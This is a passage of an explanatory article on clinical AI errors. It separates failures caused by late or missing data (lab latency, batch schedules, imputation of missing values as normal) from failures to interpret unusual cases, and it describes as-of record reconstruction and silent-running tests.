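# Errors of data timing and missed unusual cases in clinical AI

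## Two kinds of error and how to tell them apart

Clinical artificial intelligence is software used to estimate a patient's risk, to read images and signals such as X-rays and heart tracings, or to work with the text of patient records. Developers fit its models to past data, and the models return a score, a label or a passage of text for each new patient. Two kinds of error can look the same to staff at the bedside, because in both the patient was ill and the system reported nothing wrong. In a data timing error, the system ran before the decisive result had arrived. In a missed unusual case, the result was available but the system treated it as normal.

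Both errors occur in three sorts of system. The first is the risk score, a number computed from values in the electronic record, such as age, pulse, laboratory results and drug orders. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, estimates the risk of sepsis (organ damage from the body's response to an infection) on a scale from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. According to its maker, 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

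Systems that read images and signals take a scan or a tracing and return a finding. They usually receive the whole file at once, so they depend less on the timing of the record, though they may lack an earlier scan that a radiologist would have pulled up for comparison. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to generate text, summarise records, sort patients by urgency or advise clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes one that advised clinicians during live visits. Clinicians who had it made fewer errors in history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment than those who did not.

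### The path of one blood test

A laboratory result is produced in steps, and a system can read the record after any of them. *In-depth investigation of turn-around time of full blood count tests* (Mutema, Chapanduka and colleagues, 2021) timed 1,176 full blood counts (red cells, white cells and platelets) from one outpatient clinic in Cape Town. The table gives the median times and what a system would typically find in the record at each point.

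| Step | Median minutes since the step before | What a system finds just afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician orders the test | not timed | An order without a value |
| Staff collect the blood | not timed | Still no value, perhaps a collection time |
| Laboratory registers the sample | 96 | Still no value |
| Analyser returns a provisional result | 44 | A value that laboratory staff have not checked |
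| Laboratory authorises and releases it | 7 | A final value that no clinician may have seen |
| Clinician reviews it | 114 | The value, and soon the clinician's response to it |

The median time from collection to review was 275 minutes. Clinicians opened 38.6% of the results more than four hours after release, and the slowest tenth took more than ten days, probably because results that arrived outside clinic hours had to wait for the patient's next appointment. These times come from one clinic that used paper request forms in 2018. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes other laboratories, where software checks results before release.

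The order of the steps carries over to other hospitals better than the timings in minutes do, although hospitals name and record the steps differently. *Mapping Turnaround Times (TAT) to a Generic Timeline*, a systematic review, found 15 separate time points in published definitions of turnaround time, some with more than one name. At the hospital in *Designing optimizing procedures for task switching to ensure efficiency*, a sample can move on even if staff skip the first receipt scan, so a blank receipt time there does not mean the sample never arrived.

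A system may be unable to read a result even after it is released, because many systems read a copy of the record that lags behind. Latency is the time between a result becoming final and the system being able to read it. Parts of one result can have different latencies. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) report in *Mind the Performance Gap* that at the University of Michigan, the flag marking a laboratory value as abnormal could appear up to a day after the value itself. Until the flag appeared, a system that read the flag and ignored the number would have had no sign that the value was abnormal.

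### One patient for each error

A timing failure is an error that occurs because the system ran when a result was missing, out of date or not yet reviewed. In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery in a hospital that computes kidney-injury scores for many patients at once, in a batch run at 02:00 every night. A nurse draws her blood at 01:15. At 02:40 the laboratory reports that her creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, has more than doubled since the previous morning. The batch run had only the previous morning's normal value, so it put her in the lowest risk group. The day team reads the list of risk groups from that run at 07:00.

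The definition also covers a value that was present but unchecked. For example, a clotted sample can give a provisional platelet count that is far too low, and a system that reads the count before the laboratory withdraws it may raise a false alarm.

An interpretive failure is an error that a system makes even though it had the evidence it needed. The second invented patient is a 74-year-old man with diabetes who comes in tired and nauseated, without chest pain. At 14:05 the laboratory releases his result for troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle, and it is three times the upper limit of normal. At 15:00 a language model reads the referral and the troponin result, writes that the symptoms fit a stomach infection, and places him in the routine queue. He is having a heart attack with an unusual presentation, meaning that its signs, images or values differ from those of most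 cases.

### The rerun test

Rerunning the system on the complete record distinguishes the two errors. The fault was timing if the answer becomes right, and interpretation if it stays wrong. When the 02:40 creatinine is included, the woman's score rises and she moves to the top of the list. The man's record was already complete at 15:00, so a rerun sends him to the routine queue again.

The "complete" record used in the rerun should include the final result of every sample and examination taken before the original run, but leave out the diagnoses, specialist notes and treatments that came afterwards. A chart opened a month later contains those too, and they can reveal the answer. If the input includes the kidney specialist's letter, a correct answer doesn't show that the model could have reached it from the results alone.

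As a baseline for the comparison, investigators should rerun the system on the as-of record before trying the complete one. The as-of record is the patient record exactly as it could be seen at the time of the original run, without later additions or corrections. This rerun should reproduce the error. If it doesn't, something other than the record has changed, perhaps the model version. Language models can also vary from run to run. *ClinEdge* (2026), an expert-graded benchmark of difficult real cases, lists 18 failure modes, one of which is that the same system gave materially different answers to the same case on different dates. A single rerun of a language model is therefore weak evidence. If ten runs on the as-of record give nine wrong answers and ten on the complete record give one, the missing result explains nearly all of the error.

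Some wrong answers persist on the rerun even though they are not errors of medical judgement. In one *ClinEdge* case, a system stated that a CT scan had not been uploaded, although the scan was part of the case. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* reports a related pattern in 300 charts. In that study, 22 failures came from extraction, where formatting or parsing problems kept a value from reaching the later steps, and few came from faulty logic. Reviewers should therefore check the log of what the model received before they call a failure interpretive. The study's human reviewers also disagreed with one another on 28 of the charts, and when the correct answer is unsettled, a rerun cannot show whether the system got it right.

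The as-of record is only as accurate as its clock times. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) describes devices with unsynchronised clocks, staff who chart from memory after an emergency, and software that turns a missing time into midnight. AI scribes, programs that draft the visit note, also add errors. In *One note in three* (2026), a check of three scribes, a patient's remark that the pain "started yesterday" became a precise date and time of day. When two events are minutes apart, their recorded order may not show which came first.

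### When both faults are present

A late result and an unusual presentation can hide each other. Suppose a woman of 82 arrives confused, with a temperature of 35.6 °C and sepsis from a gallbladder infection. Her sepsis score, calculated at 06:00, is 20, below the hospital's alert threshold of 50. Her lactate, a blood value that rises when tissues run short of oxygen, enters the record at 06:40.

The investigators add the lactate and rerun the model. The score rises to 34, which is still too low for an alert, so by the simple rule the fault is interpretive, meaning that the model has learned to rely on fever. They then remove the lactate and change her temperature to 39.0 °C. The score is 41, and now the unusual presentation seems not to matter either. The score reaches 63 only when they make both changes. Each fault looks harmless while the other remains, so the investigators need all four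 runs to show that both need repair. The edited temperature makes this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because a real patient with a fever would probably have a faster pulse as well.

Language models can also mix the two kinds of error when they guess to fill a gap in the record. *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* tested a model that scores the risk of clots in the veins. One item in the score is whether the patient has been in bed for more than 72 hours. Where this was not recorded, the model inferred bed rest from notes about a limb dressing and a raised limb. An entry about the patient's activity might have prevented the error, and so might a model that answered "not documented". The rerun test could not have separated the missing entry from the model's guess as causes, because there was no later, fuller record to use.

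### Other ways to divide the errors

The split into timing and interpretive failures is a working division, not an agreed standard. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the headings data pathology, algorithmic bias and human–AI interaction. Data pathology there mainly means unrepresentative training data, so a late laboratory result has no obvious place. But the third heading includes clinicians who stop checking the machine, a problem that cannot be detected by a test that only reruns the software.

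*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* traces faulty predictions to hardware failure, a non-robust model or improper input. It scores the risk of each by multiplying ratings for frequency, severity and the chance of passing unnoticed. The non-robust model scores 240 and improper input only 30, partly because the paper rates bad input as easier for staff to notice. That seems optimistic for timing failures, since yesterday's creatinine value still looks plausible today. Other schemes follow an event through to its remedy. For example, *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) covers the trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action.

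### Counting the errors

The usual accuracy measures are calculated from four counts. The counts below come from *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, which ran a sepsis model hour by hour on the records of 17,441 past hospital stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 388 | 3,144 | 3,532 |
| Not flagged | 169 | 13,740 | 13,909 |
| Total | 557 | 16,884 | 17,441 |

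Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, here 388 of 557 (69.7%). The system missed the other 169, a miss rate of 30.3%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system leaves unflagged, here 13,740 of 16,884 (81.4%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 388 of 3,532 (11.0%). It depends heavily on how common the disease is. If half the stays had involved sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 79%, so a developer's test set with a far larger share of sick people than a ward can make the system's alerts look more reliable than they would be on the ward.

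These four measures require a fixed alert threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

None of these figures measures how many of the 169 missed stays were timing failures, and the way evaluators count can hide such failures. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied version 2 of the Epic model over 31,951 stays. The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per stay and 0.62 when they judged predictions hour by hour. Several things contribute to that gap, but counting one score per stay keeps only the highest score in a window, so a higher score at 06:00 hides a 02:00 run that lacked a result.

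Wong and colleagues followed the developer's advice to leave out first-hour scores for patients who had no blood count yet, because those scores had varied too much in the developer's own tests. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis stays, depending on the health system. Their reported AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 applies only to the patients who remained.

With AUROC the rerun test extends from one patient to a whole hospital. Ötles and colleagues ran a model for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that patients can catch in hospital, on live data for a year without showing clinicians the scores. They later extracted the same 26,864 stays from the research database and ran the same model again. Writing $p(f, D)$ for the AUROC of model $f$ on data $D$, the cost of the live feed was

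$$p(f, D_{\text{later}}) - p(f, D_{\text{live}}) = 0.783 - 0.767 = 0.016.$$

The difference was not statistically significant, and an average is a poor guide to individual cases. In 46 stays the two scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 41 of those the live feed had failed to run on many days. For the first half of the study, the researchers also replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the later version. Using the later data on past medications raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, while using the later laboratory results left it almost unchanged at 0.768. The comparison showed that late laboratory values were not the main problem for this model at this hospital.

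A hospital can use these findings to decide what to fix. It fixes a timing failure by changing the data feed or the schedule, which can mean moving the batch run, delaying the score until the needed result is in, or using a more stable data source. The Michigan team, for example, replaced medication orders, which physicians often cancel or change, with records of the doses patients received. To fix an interpretive failure, the hospital needs to work on the model, the limits on its use, and the human review around it. Running the kidney score at 04:00 would have helped the woman whose creatinine result came in at 02:40, but retraining it would not have. The man with the raised troponin would have stayed in the routine queue under any schedule.

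## Mapping when each result reaches the system

Anyone who tests or approves a clinical system first needs a timetable of its inputs. For each input, the timetable lists the time of every step already described for a blood test, from collection to a clinician's review. It also lists when software copied the value into the database that the system reads and when the system first used it. "Resulted" is the time a value first existed, and "released" is the time the laboratory or the nurse put it in the record.

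The table fills this in, with invented times, for the woman recovering from bowel surgery whose hospital computes kidney-injury scores at 02:00 every night.

| Input | Collected | Resulted | Released | Copied | First read by the system | Reviewed by a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Tue 01:15 | Tue 02:33 | Tue 02:40 | Tue 02:50 | Wed 02:00 | Tue 07:20 |
| Blood pressure | Tue 00:30 | Tue 00:30 | Tue 03:10 | Tue 04:00 | Wed 02:00 | Tue 07:20 |
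| Dose of a painkiller that can harm the kidneys | Mon 22:00 | Mon 22:00 | Mon 22:05 | Tue 01:00 | Tue 02:00 | Tue 09:00 |
| Kidney disease diagnosed at another hospital | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 | Never | Never | Tue 08:00 |

The creatinine result took ten minutes to copy and then sat unused for more than 23 hours. The blood pressure was late because the nurse measured it at 00:30 but didn't type it in until 03:10.

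The last row is easy to leave out, since an input that never arrives produces no delay to measure. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a model run at Stanford that predicted the result of a genetic test for blood cancers. A haematologist reviewed cases where the model and the physicians disagreed widely, and found that some of the disagreements came from earlier mutation results in outside records or free text, which the model could not read.

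A realistic timetable needs a spread of times for each input, such as the median and the slowest 5%, measured over several weeks that include weekends and a public holiday. The time when a value was copied is often the hardest to find, because the record may not store it. Testers can measure it by querying the system's database every few minutes and noting when each new value first appears.

### Copies, live feeds and changed entries

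Hospitals rarely let analytic software run heavy queries on the database staff use to give care, so many systems work from a copy. At the University of Michigan, software copied most of the record into a reporting database every night, and a second process passed it on to a research warehouse. Ötles and colleagues put the total delay at between one day and one week. That was too slow for daily infection scores, so they built a second feed for medications, vital signs and patient locations, with a delay of less than eight hours. Staff there could take up to eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift, to record information that was not urgent. The team called this feed "near real-time", and a buyer who sees that phrase in a specification should ask for the delay in hours.

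The Michigan model produced no scores on 10 of 356 days, after a fault in the admissions feed delayed some of the data. Kim and colleagues avoided the nightly copy by querying the live database directly, but the live inputs were distributed differently from the archived ones used in training. During the study, an update to the record software also changed how it named medications. A timetable therefore needs checking again after every such update.

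Backdating can make late data appear to have arrived on time. The record lists the woman's blood pressure at 00:30, when it was measured, so someone who opens the chart a week later would think it was available to the 02:00 run. Only the time of entry, if the hospital keeps it, shows that it wasn't. Some bedside devices avoid this problem by setting the time themselves. *Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* describes a hospital where a handheld device timestamps each set of vital signs when the nurse completes it. But if a nurse writes a reading on paper and types it in an hour later, it appears an hour more recent than it is.

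Corrections can have the same effect as backdating. SimpleReport's *correct a previous test result*, a help page for a US government test-reporting tool, tells users to enter the corrected result under the date and time of the original test. The wrong result stays visible in SimpleReport with a line through it. But if a database copies only the current values, it will show the corrected result at a time when the record still held the wrong one.

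For this reason the timetable should also have a column for corrections, including those to results marked final. The College of American Pathologists' *Horror Stories in Pathology Informatics* (2026) describes a real case with the identifying details changed. A 10-month-old boy came to an emergency department with a fever. The laboratory had recently begun using a reformulated stain, and the image software that sorts blood cells misclassified his neutrophils, white cells that fight bacteria, as eosinophils, another kind of white cell. A technologist noticed and relabelled the cells, but this did not change the reported count. The technologist then left to deal with an urgent test and, on returning, finalised the report with the neutrophil field empty.

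The infant's chart now showed no neutrophils, which can mean leukaemia. Staff gave him high-dose intravenous antibiotics and a bed on the cancer ward, and booked a bone marrow biopsy for the next day. The next morning, his count was normal. Any risk score that ran overnight would have used the same false result, and waiting for the "final" label would not have prevented the error.

### The delay of a batch run

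Suppose a system runs every $B$ hours and the latency is $L$ hours. A result that becomes final now is readable in $L$ hours and then waits for the next run. If results become final evenly through the day, that wait is anywhere from zero to $B$ hours, with an average of $B/2$. So

$$\text{average delay} = L + \frac{B}{2}, \qquad \text{longest delay} = L + B.$$

A nightly run with a latency of two hours ($B = 24$, $L = 2$) first uses a result 14 hours after it is final on average, and 26 hours at worst. If one run fails, the worst case becomes 50 hours.

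| Hours between runs | Latency in hours | Average delay in hours | Longest delay in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 14 | 26 |
| 12 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 8.1 | 8.25 |

Running a system more often helps only until latency accounts for most of the delay. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (Barry, Purdue and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static predictions, made in a batch or at one point in time, from real-time predictions, which follow changes in the patient's data. The system in the last row counts as real-time if judged only by its schedule, but it may be working from the previous shift's data.

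The average also assumes an even flow of results, but many wards draw blood in a morning round. Suppose a system runs at 06:00 every day with a latency of two hours. A result that becomes final at 07:00 misses that day's run and is first used at 06:00 the next day, 23 hours later. A result that becomes final at 04:30 waits 25.5 hours, because the system can't read it until 06:30, after that day's run. Moving the run to 11:00 would cut the delay for the 07:00 result to four hours, but a result that becomes final at 10:00 would then wait until the next day. The hospital would therefore choose the run time based on when its own results become final.

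Whether a delay matters depends on how much warning the system gives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 hospital visits without showing clinicians the scores. At a threshold that caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, by the definition used to train the model, the median warning came 3.4 hours ahead, and a quarter of warnings came 0.9 hours ahead or less. If the model ran nightly instead of every 15 minutes, as is usual, the wait for the next run alone would average 12 hours, more than three times the median warning.

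Few developers publish the figures that a hospital would need for this calculation. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model for Postoperative In-Hospital Mortality* reports a median scoring time of 11.4 milliseconds per patient, excluding data extraction. It also reports that the study did not measure live data availability or streaming latency. Developers can easily measure scoring speed on their own computers, but latency depends on each hospital's data feeds, so the hospital will usually have to measure it locally.

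### Unreviewed results that look neglected

Running a system too early can also raise false alarms. Some hospitals use software to search for results that nobody has acted on. If it runs before clinicians have had a reasonable chance to look at a new result, it wrongly flags that result as neglected.

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the size of the problem. The average number of items waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one waits. For a department that receives 200 results a day and reviews them after 12 hours on average, or half a day,

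$$N = \lambda W = 200 \times 0.5 = 100.$$

About 100 results are unreviewed at any moment, so a check at midnight flags about that many even if none is late. It probably flags more, because clinicians do most of their reviewing by day.

The law uses the mean waiting time, and a few very slow reviews can pull the mean far above the median. At the Cape Town clinic described earlier, the median time from release to review was 114 minutes. Using that median instead of the mean would give an estimate of 16 unreviewed results at a clinic receiving 200 a day. But the slowest tenth of reviews took more than ten days, which alone adds more than a day to the mean, so the true number would exceed 200.

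The usual remedy is a grace period, a minimum age below which the checker ignores an unreviewed result. The next table assumes that every waiting result has the same chance of review in the next hour, however long it has waited. Under that assumption, a grace period of $g$ hours leaves $100 \times e^{-g/12}$ false flags. A grace period also delays the discovery of truly forgotten results, and the last column shows how long they stay hidden when the check runs once a day.

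| Grace period | Results flagged although review is under way | Time until a forgotten result is first flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 to 24 hours |
| 12 hours | 37 | 12 to 36 hours |
| 24 hours | 14 | 24 to 48 hours |
| 48 hours | 2 | 48 to 72 hours |

With a grace period of 24 hours, a result released at 07:00 on Monday is 17 hours old at the first midnight check, so the check does not flag it. The next check flags it a day later, when it is 41 hours old. That delay may be acceptable for a routine cholesterol test, but a dangerously high potassium level can kill within hours. A single grace period will therefore be too long for some results and too short for others.

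Vital-sign protocols tie the grace period for a late check to its urgency. *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* analysed nearly 2.9 million sets of observations in a UK hospital where sicker patients are due for checks more often. A set counted as delayed when it was overdue by more than 33% of the planned interval, and as missed at more than 67%. Those limits fall at 80 and 100 minutes for a patient due in 60 minutes, and at about 16 and 20 hours for a patient due in 12 hours. A hospital could set limits for unreviewed results in the same way, based on how quickly each kind of result needs a response.

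### How a gap becomes a normal value

Several common ways of filling in a model's missing inputs make the patient look well. The simplest is to treat a missing value as normal. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a severity score used in intensive care, scores each of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4. An organ without a measurement usually gets 0, so a patient whose liver test is still pending gets the same liver score as one whose liver is healthy.

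Missing results affect many patients. Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, applied the original SOFA score and its new version, SOFA-2, to 29,820 admissions in Sweden. On the first day, the liver value was missing in 27.7% of admissions and the clotting value in 14.2%. *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* had the liver value for only 63.4% of its patients, and it warns that its scores probably understate how ill they were.

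Assuming that missing results are normal has some support. When Helleberg and colleagues replaced the assumed normal values with multiple imputation, which estimates several plausible values from the patient's other data, the scores became worse at separating patients who died from those who survived. A likely reason is that doctors tend not to order a liver test when they see no sign of liver trouble, so the absence of a test is mild evidence of health. That reasoning fails when a doctor has ordered a test but the laboratory has not finished it, because the order may mean that the doctor was worried. Software that stores both cases as the same blank will also assume a normal result for the unfinished test, where the assumption is least justified.

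Partly recorded data can also come from sicker patients. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, examined 16,795 sets of vital signs from 200 patients after surgery. Of the incomplete sets, 15.1% contained a reading that should have raised an alert, compared with 7.6% of the complete sets. The paper charts came from one hospital, but the finding is a reason not to assume that gaps occur mostly in healthy patients.

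A second method is to carry the last value forward, as happened with the woman whose normal creatinine from the previous morning was used in place of the new one. This is reasonable when a value changes slowly, but risky when it can double overnight. Limiting how long a value can be carried forward can also mislead. In its analysis of deaths, *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* carried values forward for at most 24 hours, then assumed they were normal. Under that rule, a patient with a badly abnormal liver result on Monday morning and no repeat test appears to recover on Tuesday morning, when the old value expires.

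*Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* made artificial gaps in recordings and checked how filling them changed patients' early warning scores. Carrying the last value or the average forward changed the scores more than drawing a straight line between the readings on either side of the gap. A live system cannot draw that line because the reading after the gap has not yet been taken, so a method that performs well on archived data may be unavailable at the bedside.

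A third method fills in missing values with an average from other patients. *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts death in patients with sepsis and liver injury, used medians from the training hospital's patients, unchanged, to fill in missing values at a second site. A patient there with a missing value then looks typical of the training hospital's patients, regardless of what the clinicians at the second site suspect.

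Data-cleaning rules can also create gaps. *Development and Validation of Deep-Learning-Based Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Prediction System* treats laboratory values outside a set range as missing and fills in the previous value. This removes typing errors, but if the range is too narrow, it also replaces a true, alarming result with an earlier, normal one. The system gives a score even when only one input is present, so a score can depend almost entirely on filled-in values.

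Defaults for single inputs are less visible. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, the sepsis model read a missing oxygen-delivery value as room air. If a nurse has started a patient on oxygen but not yet charted it, a blood oxygen level of 95% looks like a reading on room air, although it may depend on the extra oxygen. The model received other missing values as blanks. It is an ensemble of decision trees, a type of model that usually learns in training which branch to take when a value is absent. It can therefore come to treat "not measured" as a sign of health, even though no one wrote that rule.

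Language models can make the same substitution when they write summaries. If the notes never mention blood thinners, a summary may state that the patient takes none, and a surgeon reading it cannot tell whether anyone checked. Published measurements of this error are scarce, and the nearest documented case involves coded data. *Development, external validation and integration into clinical workflow of machine learning models* describes British models for assessing patients before surgery. A large share of the patients in the training data had no medications recorded. The data did not show whether these patients took no medicines or their medicines had not been recorded, and the developers treated them all as taking none. They expect the models to improve once the two groups can be told apart.

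### Image findings that arrive after the report

Software that reads images has the scan from the start, but its answer can reach the radiologist too late. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* timed a system that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The system took about 11 seconds per scan, while radiologists working alone averaged 5.26 minutes. Those figures leave out the time to send the scan to the software and return the answer to the radiologist's screen, so they don't show whether the answer would arrive before the radiologist finished.

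*Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* measured how long a tool that marks fractures on X-rays took to deliver its output to the hospital's image viewer. The output appeared a mean of 8 minutes after the X-ray arrived in the viewer, with a median of 7 and a range of 6 to 23. If a radiologist had already opened the image, the mark did not appear until they closed and reopened it. The manufacturer attributed this to the viewer. The investigators never found out why the delay varied so much.

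The output comes too late whenever the delivery delay is longer than the time the image waits to be opened plus the time the radiologist spends reading it. Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how often this could matter, although they concern different products and different scans. With a delivery delay of 8 minutes and a reading time of 5.26 minutes, the output comes too late if the radiologist opens the image within 2.7 minutes of its arrival. With the longest delay of 23 minutes, it comes too late if they open the image within about 18 minutes. Radiologists open urgent scans soonest, so late output will tend to affect the patients for whom a missed finding matters most. Published counts of how many reports radiologists sign before the output arrives are hard to find, but a hospital can produce its own by comparing signing and arrival times in its logs.

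An image without a mark is ambiguous for the same reason. The software may have found nothing, it may still be running, or the viewer may not have refreshed. In its first year the fracture tool ran only at night and at weekends, so an unmarked image on a weekday morning had not been analysed. The viewer needs to show these states separately. When a finding arrives after the radiologist has signed the report, someone also has to receive it and compare it with the report, or a correct finding will remain unread in the archive.

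### Choosing when to run and what to show

A system can run on a schedule or in response to an event. Kim and colleagues used an event at Stanford, where an order for the genetic test triggered an alert that clinicians could not see. The alert made the software collect live data and compute a prediction. Using an event removes the wait for the next scheduled run, $B$ in the delay formula, and leaves only the latency.

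The right trigger depends on what the model does. An order suits a model that advises on ordering, but a kidney score triggered by the order for a creatinine test would always run before the result was available. It should run when the laboratory releases the value, and again if the laboratory corrects it. Event-triggered systems also do not run when an expected event fails to happen, for example when a sample gets lost on its way to the laboratory. A scheduled run once or twice a day can catch those patients, so many hospitals will want both event triggers and scheduled runs. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* describes a design of this kind for heart injury around surgery, with predictions at adjustable intervals or on demand, though its developers had yet to deploy it.

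An explicit "pending" state keeps the system from treating a missing result as a value. The record should show whether a test was never ordered, is in progress, or has a provisional or final result, and the model should receive that status along with any number. The College of American Pathologists' podcast proposes a related safeguard, that laboratories require staff to enter a figure for neutrophils every time, even if it is zero. This might have prompted the technologist to recheck the infant's count, though it would not have corrected the count itself.

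The display should also show the age of the data. If it had read "Creatinine from yesterday 06:10, new result pending", the day team caring for the woman after bowel surgery would have known to look for the new value before trusting the list. "Score computed at 02:00" would have been little help. The handheld devices described earlier do something similar for vital signs. They show a white clock when less than a quarter of the interval between sets remains, an amber one when the next set is due, and a red one when it is overdue by 30% of the interval.

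The strictest choice is to withhold the score when a key input is missing. The same devices do this by calculating an early warning score only after the nurse has entered every vital sign. But some sick patients then have no score, and the figures from Clifton and colleagues suggest that these may be the patients who most need an alert. When the system withholds a score, it should therefore create a task for a named person, such as measuring the missing value or telephoning the laboratory.

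When a score adds up points, the system can show a range instead of refusing to give a score. If a patient's SOFA total is 5 without the liver value, the true total lies between 5 and 9, because the liver can add at most 4. If the hospital calls a senior doctor at 8, a display reading "5 to 9, liver result pending" shows that the missing test could change the decision. A patient who already has 8 points without the liver value needs the call before the result arrives. For other models, the software can compute the score with a low, a middle and a high value for the missing result. If all three lead to the same action, the missing result does not matter for that patient at that moment.

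## Testing with the record as it stood at the time

Testers can use a timetable of inputs to work out what a system could have read at any past moment, but this is seldom done in tests of risk scores. Ötles and colleagues point out that work on these scores has relied almost entirely on research archives, which hold each hospital stay in its finished form. A finished record contains more than a live system could have read at the time, so a system tested on it can look better than it will be in use.

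### What an archive adds

The difference can be large, as in the case of the woman recovering from bowel surgery. The table compares her archived record with the data available to the 02:00 batch run. As before, the details are invented.

| Item | In the archive | At 02:00 on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine from the 01:15 blood sample | More than double Monday's value, listed under 01:15 | No result yet, so the latest value is Monday's normal one |
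| Blood pressure measured at 00:30 | Listed under 00:30 | Not yet typed in |
| Order for the painkiller that can harm the kidneys | Stopped on Tuesday at 09:15 | Open, with no end time |
| Diagnosis codes for the stay | Acute kidney injury | None |

A model that reads the middle column will put her in the highest risk group, and the test will count a success that the live system could not have achieved. Researchers call it leakage when a test gives the model information that nobody could have read at the time of the prediction. Discharge codes are the most serious case. Coders assign them after the patient has gone home, but a database may attach them to the whole stay, so a careless query returns the diagnosis as if doctors had known it on the first day.

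Some entries that look permanent can change. At Michigan, staff updated home addresses and body mass index during a stay, and the names of laboratory results could change when a first result led to further testing. The code that marks someone as an inpatient could also change, so the list of patients in a test on archived data may differ from the list a live system would have scored.

### Rebuilding the as-of record

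To rebuild the record for a past moment, testers need to know when the system could first read each entry, and they need every earlier version of it. Let $a_v$ be the time at which version $v$ of an entry became readable. For a run at time $t$, the model should receive

$$x(t) = x_{v^*}, \qquad v^* = \text{the version with the latest } a_v \le t.$$

This one rule deals with late results, backdated entries and corrections. The woman's blood pressure has an $a_v$ of 04:00, so the 02:00 run doesn't receive it. If a laboratory corrects a count at noon, a run at 11:00 receives the wrong count. If no version qualifies, the testers should enter the status of the test, such as "pending", if the live system would have had it.

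Later records should be used only to establish how the patient turned out. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) allows later information to supply the outcome but never the inputs. Keeping outcomes in a separate table and joining them to the scores only after the model has run makes mistakes less likely.

Many hospitals have overwritten the earlier versions of their records. Testers can sometimes recover them from the messages that the laboratory system sent, from the audit trail of changes, or from old backups. If not, they can estimate $a_v$ by adding the measured latency to the time each result became final. Using the slowest 5% of latencies is safer than using the median, because it errs towards giving the model too little information. These estimates cannot recover the original value of a result that someone later corrected. Ötles and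 colleagues argue for databases that record their state at every moment, and cite a system at Netflix that does this. A hospital planning to buy a risk score next year could start saving daily snapshots now.

The rebuilt record itself needs to be checked. If the hospital has stored a few weeks of the inputs a live system received, testers can compare them with the rebuilt inputs item by item. When one input differs, the cause is usually a wrong assumption about its timing, which testers can correct before they rebuild the remaining months.

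### Silent running and the Michigan study

Silent running avoids the need to reconstruct the record. The system runs on live data and stores its scores without showing them to the people giving care. The test then includes delays that nobody thought to put in the timetable and days when the data feed breaks down.

The study by Ötles and colleagues is the example to follow for this kind of test. Their score predicts which adult inpatients will test positive for *Clostridioides difficile* later in the stay. It is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs to a probability. They fitted it to 175,934 stays from 2013 to 2017, of which 1,589 involved the infection. It uses 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the patient received a certain drug or whether a value fell in the highest fifth. The score ran daily from 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021.

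The data reached the model by the two routes described earlier, the slow one through the research warehouse and the faster live feed. The live feed took laboratory results and admissions from direct interfaces but still drew older patient history from the warehouse. The warehouse route identified patients by the inpatient code, while the live feed used the hospital's census of occupied beds, which was reliable on the day.

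The later extraction of the same stays through the archive route gave the researchers three sets of results to compare.

| Data | Stays | Infections | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, 2019–20 | 25,341 | 157 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Live feed, 2020–21 | 26,864 | 188 | 0.767 | 0.189 |
| Archive, 2020–21, extracted afterwards | 26,864 | 188 | 0.783 | 0.186 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for an infection and 0 for none. A lower score is better.

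With only the first two rows, a hospital would see the AUROC fall by 0.011 and might well blame the pandemic, which had changed wards and admissions between the two years. The third row separates the effect of time from the cost of the live feed, the 0.016 calculated earlier:

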